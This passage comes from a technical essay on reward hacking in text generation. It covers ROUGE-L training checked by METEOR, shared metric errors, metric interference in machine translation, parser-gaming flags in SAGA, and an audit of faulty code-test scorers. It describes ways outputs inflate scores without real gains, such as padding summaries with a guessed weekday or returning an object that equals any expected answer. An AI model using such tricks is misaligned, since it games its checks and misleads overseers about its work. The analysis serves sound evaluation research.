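| Standard, coverage, CNN/Daily Mail | 35.95 → 36.16 | 18.70 → 19.70 |
| Second decoder, coverage, CNN/Daily Mail | 36.73 → 37.06 | 19.48 → 20.51 |
| Standard, coverage, DUC-2002 | 33.92 → 36.13 | 13.65 → 15.12 |
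| Second decoder, coverage, DUC-2002 | 34.43 → 37.71 | 13.82 → 15.88 |

METEOR and ROUGE-L both rose in every row. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, METEOR rose more than ROUGE-L each time, even though ROUGE-L was the reward. We would not expect this from a model that had only learned to exploit features peculiar to ROUGE-L. The summaries may have covered more of the important content, or they may have become longer.

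Jiang and Bansal report summary lengths to compare the standard network with the one that has a second decoder. After supervised training, summaries averaged 65.88 words with the standard network and 66.42 with the second decoder, and the difference was also less than one word after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the second decoder didn't raise the scores simply by making summaries longer, but it doesn't show whether the ROUGE-L reward did. In their human evaluation, readers preferred the second-decoder model by 49 to 31, with 20 ties, but did not compare summaries from before and after reinforcement learning.

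### Copied and rewritten sentences

*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) uses one network to select sentences from the article and another to rewrite them. Reinforcement learning changes only the selector, which prevents the rewriter from learning to write fragments that raise the score. For each selected sentence, the reward is the ROUGE-L F1 score of its rewritten version against a sentence of the reference. Extra sentences earn nothing, and when the selector stops, it receives a ROUGE-1 score for the whole summary. Chen and Bansal also trained a version that copies the selected sentences without rewriting them.

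| System | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 36.57 | 22.21 |
| Copying, supervised | 36.41 | 22.81 |
| Copying, ROUGE reward | 37.76 | 22.35 |
| Rewriting, supervised | 36.04 | 19.39 |
| Rewriting, ROUGE reward | 37.59 | 21.00 |
| Rewriting, ROUGE reward, reranking | 38.54 | 20.38 |

The ROUGE reward raised both ROUGE-L and METEOR in the rewriting version, but in the copying version it raised ROUGE-L by 1.35 points and lowered METEOR by 0.46. Chen and Bansal write that reinforcement learning improved all metrics in both settings, but their METEOR figures for the copying version contradict this.

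Every sentence comes straight from the article, so the fall must come from which sentences the selector chose, how many, and in what order, rather than from poor grammar within them. The F1 reward penalises a long sentence for its unmatched words, so training may have taught the selector to prefer shorter sentences or to stop earlier. In the rewriting version, the second network shortens the sentences before they are scored, which would weaken this incentive. This explanation would fit the results, but the paper doesn't report summary lengths for these versions.

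The last row involves no further training. For each summary, a program considers several rewritten versions of every sentence and picks the combination with the fewest repeated word sequences. ROUGE-L rose by another 0.95 points and METEOR fell by 0.62. Chen and Bansal attribute the ROUGE gain to less repetition and more concise summaries. Deleting a redundant word doesn't lower $F_{mean}$, because it shortens the output without reducing the number of matches. The reranked summaries therefore probably also lost some matching words, or had their matches broken into more pieces.

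METEOR also reverses the comparison with the simplest method, which uses the first three sentences of the article as the summary. The reranked system beats this method on every ROUGE score, which Chen and Bansal present as notable for a system that rewrites text, but it scores 1.83 points lower on METEOR. Human readers compared the reranked system only with the model by See and colleagues. They preferred the reranked system by 137 judgments to 120 for relevance and by 133 to 128 for readability, with about 40 ties on each.

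### Disagreement without a ROUGE reward

METEOR and ROUGE-L can move in opposite directions even when neither is the reward. *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write chest X-ray reports. Its reward represents each sentence as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then measures how close each output sentence is to the nearest reference sentence, and how close each reference sentence is to the nearest output sentence. Sentence order doesn't affect the reward.

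The table compares this reward with supervised training for two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model. The scores are for the report's findings section, averaged over five runs. BLEU-1 counts single words, while BLEU-4 also counts sequences of up to four words.

| Metric | 2B, supervised | 2B, reward | 4B, supervised | 4B, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.345 | 0.379 | 0.344 | 0.389 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
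| ROUGE-1 | 0.374 | 0.409 | 0.370 | 0.425 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.229 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.341 |
| METEOR | 0.324 | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.381 |

Every score rose for the larger model. For the smaller one, BLEU-1, ROUGE-1 and METEOR rose, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-2 fell, and ROUGE-L fell slightly. The smaller model seems to have used more of the reference's words but fewer of its phrases, which is plausible with a reward that compares meanings regardless of exact wording.

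The medical metrics moved in opposite directions for the smaller model too. CheXbert F1, which compares the conditions that the two reports mention, rose from 0.705 to 0.734. RadGraph F1, which compares medical terms and the relations between them, fell from 0.247 to 0.224. BLEU-4 fell in the table, which averages the scores of individual reports, but rose from 0.150 to 0.158 when Gulluk and colleagues pooled the word counts over the whole test set.

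## When a second metric is inflated along with the first

METEOR can expose an inflated ROUGE-L gain only if the habits that inflate ROUGE-L don't raise METEOR as well. The $M = Q + e$ model, which splits a score into quality and error, shows how much depends on this. Let $M$ be the training reward, and add a check metric with its own error:

$$M = Q + e, \qquad M' = Q + e'.$$

The correlation between the two errors, $r$, measures how far the two metrics overrate the same outputs. As before, suppose that $Q$, $e$ and $e'$ each have variance 1 and that the errors don't depend on quality. Picking the output with the highest $M$ out of 20 raises $Q$ and $e$ by 1.32 each. It raises $e'$ by $r$ times as much, so the check metric rises by

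$$\Delta M' = 1.32\,(1 + r).$$

| Correlation of the errors, r | Rise in M | Rise in M′ | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.64 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 1.32 |

If the two metrics' errors are independent, the check metric rises by exactly as much as quality does. If the errors are correlated at $r = 0.8$, it rises by nine tenths as much as the reward, although only half of the reward's gain is a real gain in quality. If the correlation is negative, the check metric rises less than quality does.

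A small gap between the two metrics can therefore mean that there was little inflation or that both metrics were inflated together. Researchers can calculate the correlation between $M$ and $M'$, but this doesn't give them $r$, because good outputs score high on both metrics even when the errors are unrelated. In each of the following cases, both metrics have variance 2 and their correlation is 0.9.

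| Variance of quality | Variance of each error | r | Rise in M | Rise in M′ | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 0.26 |

If the scores are normally distributed, no amount of scoring with the two metrics can tell these cases apart, even though the real improvement differs by a factor of nine. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a more general version in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any property of a text to the definition of quality and subtracting it from every metric's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if both metrics reward phrases that are common in the reference, the scores can't show whether those phrases make a text better or are an error that the metrics share, so someone has to measure quality in another way.

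Ending every summary with "Tuesday" can inflate both ROUGE-L and METEOR. For the 10-word summary with three matching words, it raises the average ROUGE-L score by about half a point on the 100-point scale. It raises METEOR's $F_{mean}$ by 1.7 points, because an unmatched word lowers $F_{mean}$ less than it lowers ROUGE-L. With the 2005 word-order penalty, the rise is still 0.8 to 1.3 points. METEOR would seem to confirm the gain, although four in five summaries now name the wrong day.

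METEOR rises more than ROUGE-L here, but the two metrics use different scales. In the model, $M$ and $M'$ are both in units of quality, whereas a point of METEOR and a point of ROUGE-L may not represent the same improvement. The difference between the raw METEOR and ROUGE-L gains is therefore not an estimate of the inflation.

### Why more metrics may not help

Reporting several check metrics helps less than their number suggests. If $J$ metrics have errors of equal variance and the correlation between any two is $r$, averaging them reduces the error only as much as

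$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}$$

independent metrics would. Five metrics with $r = 0.8$ are worth 1.19 independent ones, and no number of such metrics is worth more than 1.25. Agreement among them isn't reassuring either. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected disagreement is proportional to $1 - r$, so it shrinks as the errors become more alike, even if the errors are large.

Averaging metrics into a single reward has the same weakness. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as more reward models are added, training converges to the result of training on their average, including any bias they share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that combining several learned reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors in practice but did not eliminate it, because all the models made similar mistakes.

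Researchers can estimate $r$ from human ratings, but errors in the ratings can distort the estimate. Suppose they subtract one set of ratings from both metrics and correlate the differences. If the raters' errors have variance 1, like the metrics' errors, the correlation is 0.5 even when the true $r$ is zero, because both differences contain the same rating error. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two measurements of quality with independent errors. Subtracting one from the first metric and the other from the second gives the correct covariance.

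### Metric interference in translation

Pombal and colleagues studied related metrics in machine translation between English and German and between English and Chinese. They distinguish direct from indirect metric interference. Interference is direct when a metric is used to choose among outputs that a system has already produced, and indirect when the metric affects the model's weights, for example because it was used to select the training data. Training on ROUGE-L is indirect interference, which they expect to distort scores less than direct interference.

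To test the indirect route, they trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They selected the examples either at random or with one of three neural networks that estimate translation quality without a reference (CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX). For English to Chinese, each network gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But compared with random selection, CometKiwi's selection also raised every other metric, including BLEU, which rose from 21.70 to 26.16. The improvement over random data therefore looks real, but the ranking of the three selection methods is hard to trust. For English to German, however, the model trained on xCOMET's selection scored lower on xCOMET than the one trained on CometKiwi's.

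To study direct interference, they sampled 20 candidate translations of each text from a larger model, Tower-v2-7B. They scored each candidate using the others as references and kept the one with the highest average score, a method called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. They did this separately with four metrics: COMET and BLEURT, which are neural networks trained to imitate human ratings; chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters; and BLEU. The table gives the results for English to Chinese, scored against the human references.

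| Chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (ordinary output) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. Choosing by BLEURT raised BLEURT but slightly lowered COMET, so COMET looks like an independent check on BLEURT in these averages. In the other three translation directions, however, choosing by either metric raised the other.

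Scores for individual translations show the effect more clearly. Pombal and colleagues first compared two sizes of the Tower model without using a metric to select the output. For more than 70 percent of the translations, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction. They then compared the smaller model's ordinary output with candidates selected using COMET. For about a third of the translations, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT shifted COMET in the same way, but less.

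This comparison uses chrF as the yardstick, which is a weakness. If a translation improves by using better words that aren't in the reference, COMET should rise while chrF stays flat. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared COMET with human scores, using English-to-Chinese results from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition. They compared two systems, GPT-4 and a large Tower model whose outputs were selected using COMET, with four others. COMET overrated the Tower model relative to the human scores. This confirms that a metric's scores become inflated when it is used to select outputs. It doesn't test the claim about related metrics, because COMET was used both to select the outputs and to score them.

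### Human ratings of the chosen translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested that claim with human raters in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations of each text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used different metrics to choose among them. Raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The raters judged the translations chosen with MetricX-QE, the version of MetricX that uses no reference, worse than the model's ordinary output. The table shows the automatic scores, averaged over all 14 language pairs in the study.

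| Metric | Ordinary output | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The first three metrics all showed an improvement that the raters didn't find. Researchers could have chosen translations with MetricX-QE, evaluated them with xCOMET and CometKiwi, and reported gains that looked like independent confirmation.

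In one example of such an error, a Chinese seller says that an order hasn't gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or xCOMET produced a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Both metrics also scored this translation above the accurate ordinary output when given the human reference. CometKiwi and COMET22 scored it lower.

Choosing translations by a single metric didn't generally improve the human ratings, but choosing them by their average rank over a varied group of metrics did. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that different metrics overrate different bad translations, so averaging the ranks avoids some of the mistakes of relying on one metric. Only one person rated each translation, so the smaller differences between systems are uncertain.

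Some researchers already evaluate with several metrics to guard against interference. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one version of CometKiwi only to choose translations, then evaluated them with five other metrics, including xCOMET, and with human raters for English to Japanese. In the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, choosing by that version of CometKiwi raised xCOMET-XXL from 82.3 to 84.0, so a gain on xCOMET adds little independent support, and the human ratings are stronger evidence.

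Reinforcement learning may have caused a similar discrepancy in the 2025 competition, WMT25. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, was trained using GRPO, with xCOMET-XXL scores and grades from the language model DeepSeek V3 as rewards. The competition's automatic scores included a smaller version of xCOMET and grades from other language models. The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their outputs.

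*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people also evaluated. Human raters often placed it lower. For English to Icelandic they gave it 63.2 out of 100, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers suggest that training on metrics may explain the difference. The system was still strong, and for English to Korean it was statistically tied for first place with Gemini and the human translation. We can't tell how much of its automatic lead came from the reinforcement learning rewards, because we don't have human scores from before that training.

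### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, called MintAdjust. It replaces the inflated score with the score that other metrics would lead us to expect:

1. Collect translations from a system that no metric has influenced.
2. Score them with the interfering metric, here COMET, and with several other metrics.
3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
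4. Score the affected system with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the actual one.

The method needs no human ratings. If choosing by COMET has raised COMET much more than the other metrics, the prediction removes the excess.

They tested it on a Tower system that had used COMET to choose its translations for WMT24. The automatic ranking placed this system first for all 11 language pairs, but the human ranking didn't. The table shows how well each metric agreed with human judgments when comparing this system with its competitors, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for the confidence in each comparison.

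| Metric | All competitors | Strong competitors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (interfering) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust beats uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001 for all competitors and 0.007 for the strong ones. Other versions did better. The best, which predicted COMET from reference-based metrics and learned from the translations of all the other systems, reached 0.866. But Pombal and colleagues tried 18 combinations of metrics and training systems on this same test set, so that figure is probably too high.

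The method also can't remove errors that the metrics share. If the other metrics' errors correlate with COMET's, those metrics are inflated too, and the prediction keeps part of that inflation. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that a varied set of metrics will dilute the biases.

The table also shows that a check metric has to be independent and accurate. Replacing COMET with xCOMET or MetricX didn't improve agreement with people. chrF differs more from COMET, but it was by far the worst of the five because it follows translation quality poorly. Pombal and colleagues suspect that overlap metrics may be biased against translations chosen by neural metrics. If so, part of the 3.48-point fall in chrF didn't reflect worse translations.

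### Do ROUGE-L and METEOR share errors in the same way?

This evidence mainly concerns learned metrics, whose errors can coincide because their developers use similar training data and network designs. ROUGE-L and METEOR compare the output with the same reference and mostly match the same words. Applying the findings to these two metrics is an inference that the results for overlap metrics only partly support.

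When Pombal and colleagues used BLEU to choose among 20 candidate translations, BLEU itself fell in three of the four translation directions, so it was not inflated in those directions. With 50 candidates for English to Chinese, choosing by BLEU raised BLEU by 1.03 points and chrF by 0.79, but COMET by only 0.21. Two overlap metrics can therefore rise together when one of them is used to choose the output. Nobody rated these translations, so we don't know how much of the shared rise reflected better translation. The selection method also compared candidates with one another, whereas training on ROUGE-L compares outputs with references.

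One overlap metric can also improve while others get worse. Kovacs and colleagues chose by TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. TER improved by 3.7 points, but BLEU fell by 0.8 and chrF by 1.5. Similarly, METEOR fell below the supervised baseline when the IBM team trained its speech model on ROUGE-L.

A single value of $r$ can hide both effects. Suppose half the variance of each metric's error comes from a habit that raises both ROUGE-L and METEOR, such as guessing the weekday, and the other half comes from length, which raises one score and lowers the other. The two effects cancel, so $r$ is zero and METEOR looks independent. If the researchers compare only outputs of equal length, only the habit's effect remains, and $r$ is 1. Controlling for length removes one cause of misleading disagreement between the metrics, but it can make their remaining agreement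 less informative.

### Interpreting the two scores together

The table compares a model trained on ROUGE-L with its supervised baseline. It assumes that the same METEOR program scored both models.

| Result | What it supports | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L up, METEOR up | The text improved, and the gain isn't peculiar to ROUGE-L | Longer outputs; habits that raise both scores without helping readers; closer copying of flawed references |
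| ROUGE-L up, METEOR flat | Much of the ROUGE-L gain may be spurious | A real improvement hidden by shorter outputs; a test set too small to show a METEOR gain; a fall in quality hidden by a shared habit |
| ROUGE-L up, METEOR down | The model may be overfitting to ROUGE-L | Shorter outputs that keep the meaning; correct rewording that METEOR doesn't recognise |

Whether METEOR rises or falls doesn't settle any of these cases by itself. Output length and separate precision and recall scores can help rule out some of the explanations. A shared habit is harder to rule out because, by definition, it leaves no disagreement between the scores.

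### Errors that neither metric detects

The doctor example, again with the reference "the doctor examined the sick patients", shows several faults that both metrics largely miss. ROUGE-L uses stemming here, and METEOR is the 2005 version.

| Output | Fault | ROUGE-L F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the physician examined the ill patient" | None of substance | 0.67 | 0.998 |
| "the doctor never examined the sick patients" | Contradiction | 0.92 | 0.965 |
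| "the doctor examined the sick patients and charged them twice" | False addition | 0.75 | 0.935 |
| "the doctor examination the sick patients" | Bad grammar | 1.00 | 0.998 |

As with the contradiction, ROUGE-L scores the false addition above the correct paraphrase, while METEOR scores it slightly below. The addition lowers ROUGE-L by 0.25 but METEOR by only about 0.06, so METEOR is a weaker check on invented details than ROUGE-L, the reward it is supposed to check. A true addition of the same length would lower each score by exactly as much, because neither metric uses the source document.

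Both metrics often fail to penalize grammatical faults because they give credit for single matching words. METEOR's word-order penalty doesn't help in the last example, because all the matching words are in the right order.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, looked for such gaps by damaging human-written summaries and checking whether the scores fell. ROUGE-L failed the tests for truncated summaries and damaged punctuation. They didn't test METEOR, but it gives recall more weight than ROUGE-L does, so it should respond more to truncation and probably adds useful information about that fault.

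Flaws in the references affect both metrics. If the reference says that a doctor examined the patients when a nurse did, a model that learns to repeat this mistake scores higher on both. Such flaws are common even in professional translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined human references from nine WMT evaluations held between 2022 and 2024. Annotators had found at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the passages, depending on the evaluation.

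Kim and colleagues also tested how metrics respond to flawed references. After they had a language model swap names in the references, the chrF ranking reversed for up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems. But chrF scores rose by 43 points on average, far more than a changed name should cause, so the edited references may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues didn't test ROUGE-L or METEOR.

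### Choosing checkpoints by METEOR

METEOR also loses independence if researchers use it to make decisions during development. Suppose they train on ROUGE-L, save 20 checkpoints and keep the one with the highest METEOR score on a validation set. ROUGE-L is still the only reward, but selecting by METEOR favours a high $e'$ as well as high quality.

With the same spread among checkpoints as in the earlier ROUGE calculation, this choice raises METEOR by 0.53 points, and half of that increase is spurious even on a separate test set. The increase is large compared with the 0.66 METEOR points that Pasunuru and Bansal's news summariser gained after training on ROUGE-L.

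Choosing the learning rate or the share of the supervised loss by METEOR score has the same effect. So does training with several rewards and reporting only the model with the best METEOR score.

Researchers can avoid directly inflating METEOR during checkpoint selection by choosing checkpoints with ROUGE-L, which is already inflated by its use as the training reward. This inflates ROUGE-L further, but it affects METEOR only through the error the two metrics share. Researchers also need to choose the METEOR implementation and settings before seeing any results, and use METEOR only for the final test. If METEOR did influence the choice of model, its score is partly a result of that selection, and the paper needs another metric or human ratings as the check.

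## Checks that share less with the reward

METEOR shares its references and most of its word matches with ROUGE-L. Other checks share only one of these with ROUGE-L, or neither. The table starts with those that have the most in common with ROUGE-L.

| Check | What it still shares with ROUGE-L | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L or METEOR on new references | Word matching | Habits that raise overlap with any reference |
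| Embedding metric, such as BERTScore | The references | Errors in the references |
| Question answering about the source | At most, word matching to grade the answers | Invented details that no question covers |
| Entailment from the source | Nothing | Omissions and poor writing |
| Language-model judge | The references, if it sees them | Faults behind fluent or confident wording |
| Blind human comparison | Nothing | Errors that take expertise to notice |

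Testing against new references takes little work when another dataset already exists. Ending every summary with "Tuesday" does not raise the score if the references never name a day. On DUC-2002, for example, Pasunuru and Bansal's summariser lost most of its METEOR gain. But stray matches on words such as "in" and "and" can still raise the score with almost any English reference.

BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, so "physician" can earn credit for "doctor" without a synonym list. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human ratings on four datasets. BERTScore's correlation with the ratings was higher than ROUGE-L's on three of them, but on one of those three both correlations were negative, so higher-scoring texts tended to get lower ratings.

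Checks against the source document don't need a reference summary. The question-answering score that Scialom and colleagues used can reveal omissions from a summary, and it fell when they trained on ROUGE-L. An entailment classifier that compares the summary with the source can catch invented details, such as the claim that the doctor charged the patients twice.

Gehrmann tested this kind of check on 7,793 summaries that people had labelled as supported or not supported by the article. Language models given the same instructions as the annotators did better than a general entailment classifier, but worse than a network trained on similar human labels.

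The language models also tended to make the same choices. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though made by different companies, gave the same verdict on 89 percent of the summaries. The language models matched the human labels 70 to 74 percent of the time, and two models with that accuracy would agree on only about 60 percent of summaries if their errors were independent. A second judge therefore adds less than it seems to. Some of the shared errors may be noise in the labels, since human annotators agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time.

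Human readers can notice faults that no metric was designed to find, as the raters did with the fragments in the summaries by Paulus and colleagues. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, asked people to rate outputs on four tasks. Models trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning scored higher on the automatic metrics in all four tasks, but in two of the tasks people gave higher ratings to the model with supervised training alone. However, Gehrmann cites work in which reinforcement learning produced errors that people found increasingly hard to detect.

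### SAGA

Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, trained language models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. They used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, instead of human judges. The model completed the opening of a sentence in 8 or 16 ways, and they scored each completion by combining the parser's result with the variety of the completion's vocabulary. They then trained the model to prefer the best completion over a poor one if their scores differed enough.

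The check is Stanza, a parser that learned from other data and never enters the reward. The procedure flags a model for gaming the reward in any of three cases:

- The share of sentences that the reward parser accepts exceeds the average Stanza quality score by more than 0.20.
- Lexical diversity falls by more than 0.10 from the starting model.
- More than 15 percent of four-word sequences are repeats.

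For each parser, the table gives the percentage of completions with at least one sentence that the parser accepts. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts, and sDPO is a variant that generates and scores new completions throughout training.

| Model | Danish, reward parser | Danish, Stanza | Danish, gap | Icelandic, reward parser | Icelandic, Stanza |
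|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.0 | 86.5 | not reported | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 73.5 | 88.0 | 0.226 | 59.7 | 76.5 |
| GRPO | 88.5 | 86.5 | 0.202 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| sDPO | 85.0 | 88.0 | 0.175 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| SAGA | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.072 | 88.7 | 80.3 |

In Danish, GRPO raised the reward parser's figure by 8.5 points and left Stanza's unchanged, as we would expect from a model that games the reward. But the 0.20 rule also flags DPO, which lowered the reward parser's figure and raised Stanza's. The rule measures the gap between the two parsers' figures, which can exist before training starts. The change in that gap from the starting model would be a better guide.

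That initial difference can be large. In Icelandic, where Stanza was trained on texts from the 10th to 18th centuries, it is 0.465 for the untrained model. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore flag an Icelandic model if the reward parser's figure rises while Stanza's falls below its starting value. The models trained with GRPO and sDPO meet both conditions.

The evidence against GRPO is weak, though. Its Stanza score fell by one point on 400 completions, and the standard error of such a difference is about three points if we treat the samples as independent. A second round of SAGA training also meets the rule, with 85.4 on the reward parser and 72.0 on Stanza, but the paper doesn't flag it. The researchers instead used Stanza to decide to stop after one round. That was sensible, but it means the Icelandic Stanza gain of 4.5 points comes partly from selection. The average over three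 runs was 3.3 points.

The check was most useful when the researchers removed the vocabulary term from the Danish reward. Parse success fell only slightly, from 99.5 to 98.5 percent, but the gap rose to 0.22, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.8 to 32.5.

Native speakers then compared SAGA's completions with the starting model's without knowing which was which. Leaving ties aside, they preferred SAGA's 80 percent of the time in Icelandic and 69 percent in Danish. SAGA's completions were longer on average, but they were preferred about as often when they weren't longer. In Norwegian, where the comparison used a different model, speakers had no clear preference.

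These ratings don't fully confirm the parser results. The Icelandic speakers rated fluency half a point higher on a five-point scale but rated grammar almost the same. Language-model judges were less consistent than the overall human result suggests. On the same 25 Icelandic pairs, Claude Fable 5 preferred SAGA in 83 percent of the untied cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54 percent. The parsers and preference tests also couldn't detect that the Icelandic model had become worse at reading comprehension, where its share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.5 to 14.3 percent.

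### A check needs room to rise

Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, tested whether the choice of scorer changes the measured gain. He trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and code with several rewards, saved 32 answers to each problem, and ran every scorer on the same saved answers. A problem counts as solved if the scorer accepts at least one of the 32.

Five scorers graded the mathematics answers: exact text comparison, numerical comparison, symbolic algebra, and two language-model judges with 72 and 7 billion parameters. The starting model scored 61 to 65 percent, depending on the scorer, and gains ranged from 28 to 33 points. For any one trained model, the scorers' estimates differed by at most 1.1 points. The model trained on the 7-billion-parameter judge gained 33.0 points according to that judge and 32.9 according to exact comparison, so the reward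 score shows no sign of inflation. However, all five scorers used the same answer key, so any error in it would affect them all.

On code, the starting model already scored 96.0 and 95.5 percent under the two judges, which left only 17 and 19 of the 421 problems unsolved. After training, the scores were 0.24 to 1.43 points higher, or one to six problems. In two training runs that differed only in their random seed, the gain was three problems each time under the larger judge, but two and six under the smaller one. Fetanat concludes that the effect of training on code is unresolved.

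Headroom is the room left above the starting score. A check with too little headroom stays nearly flat even if the model improves, so someone comparing it with the reward could mistake a real gain for overfitting.

Summaries rarely score near 1 on ROUGE-L or METEOR, and a higher score can stop indicating a better summary well below that, because two good summaries of the same article use different words. If a dataset has two references per article, scoring one against the other gives a rough idea of a good score.

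A high starting score can also mean that the scorer is too lenient. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the larger judge gave the models pass rates about 5 to 9 percentage points higher than those Fetanat measured by running the tests.

### Auditing the scorer

Fetanat originally had a third kind of check for code, which ran the programs. After the first analysis, an audit found four faults in it:

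- One set of tests was never called.
- Another set was stored as text and never ran.
- Six analysis scripts counted a program as correct if it passed more than half its tests.
- A program could pass by returning an object that reported itself equal to any expected answer.

Each fault in the test code could only turn failures into passes. The same code had supplied the reward for three models, so training had rewarded some wrong programs, and testing with that code would have counted such programs as correct. Fetanat excluded those three models and withheld the test-based scores of the other trained models.

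A scorer can also reject correct work. The prompts for MBPP, another set of programming problems, didn't say what to call the function, but the tests required a particular name. When Fetanat added the name, the share of problems that the starting model solved in 128 attempts rose from 12.5 to 79.4 percent. The missing names, rather than lenient judging, explained most of the difference between the judge and the tests on those problems.

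Researchers can find many such faults by testing the scorer on cases with known results. Fetanat's repaired test code passed every reference solution and failed every deliberately wrong one. For METEOR, an exact copy of the reference should score close to 1 and never above it, and an unrelated text should score close to 0. A test with near matches would have exposed the double counting in NLTK's older code.

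### Following both scores during training

Final scores alone don't show whether METEOR peaked during training and then fell. A summariser that gains 1.5 METEOR points by the halfway point and then loses 1 point finishes with the same net gain as one that improves steadily by 0.5, but only the first has a problem that longer training would make worse. Scoring the saved checkpoints on both ROUGE and METEOR shows the difference.

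Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for the way their large network's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and has disappeared by the time the model is $e$, or about 2.7, times as far away. The reward's own score doesn't show this peak.

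Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how far a model can usefully drift when its reward comes from $M$ comparisons between pairs of texts. They assume that quality varies normally between texts with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

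where $p$ is the share of all possible texts that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further drift doesn't raise this limit, and a hundred times as many comparisons moves that point by only about 4.6 nats. In their experiments, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in measured gains.

ROUGE-L isn't trained on comparisons, so this formula doesn't give a safe distance for it. Researchers who train on ROUGE-L have to use a check metric to look for the peak.

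Ramamurthy and colleagues, who also released the RL4LMs software for this kind of training, measured the effect of training without a limit on drift. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Perplexity here measures how improbable the text is under GPT-2.

| Model | Sentiment | Perplexity | Two-word sequences used only once |
|---|---|---|---|
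| Starting model | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 | 51,151 |
| Reinforcement learning, with limit | 0.605 | 33.5 | 46,483 |
| Reinforcement learning, no limit | 0.847 | 40.7 | 32,462 |

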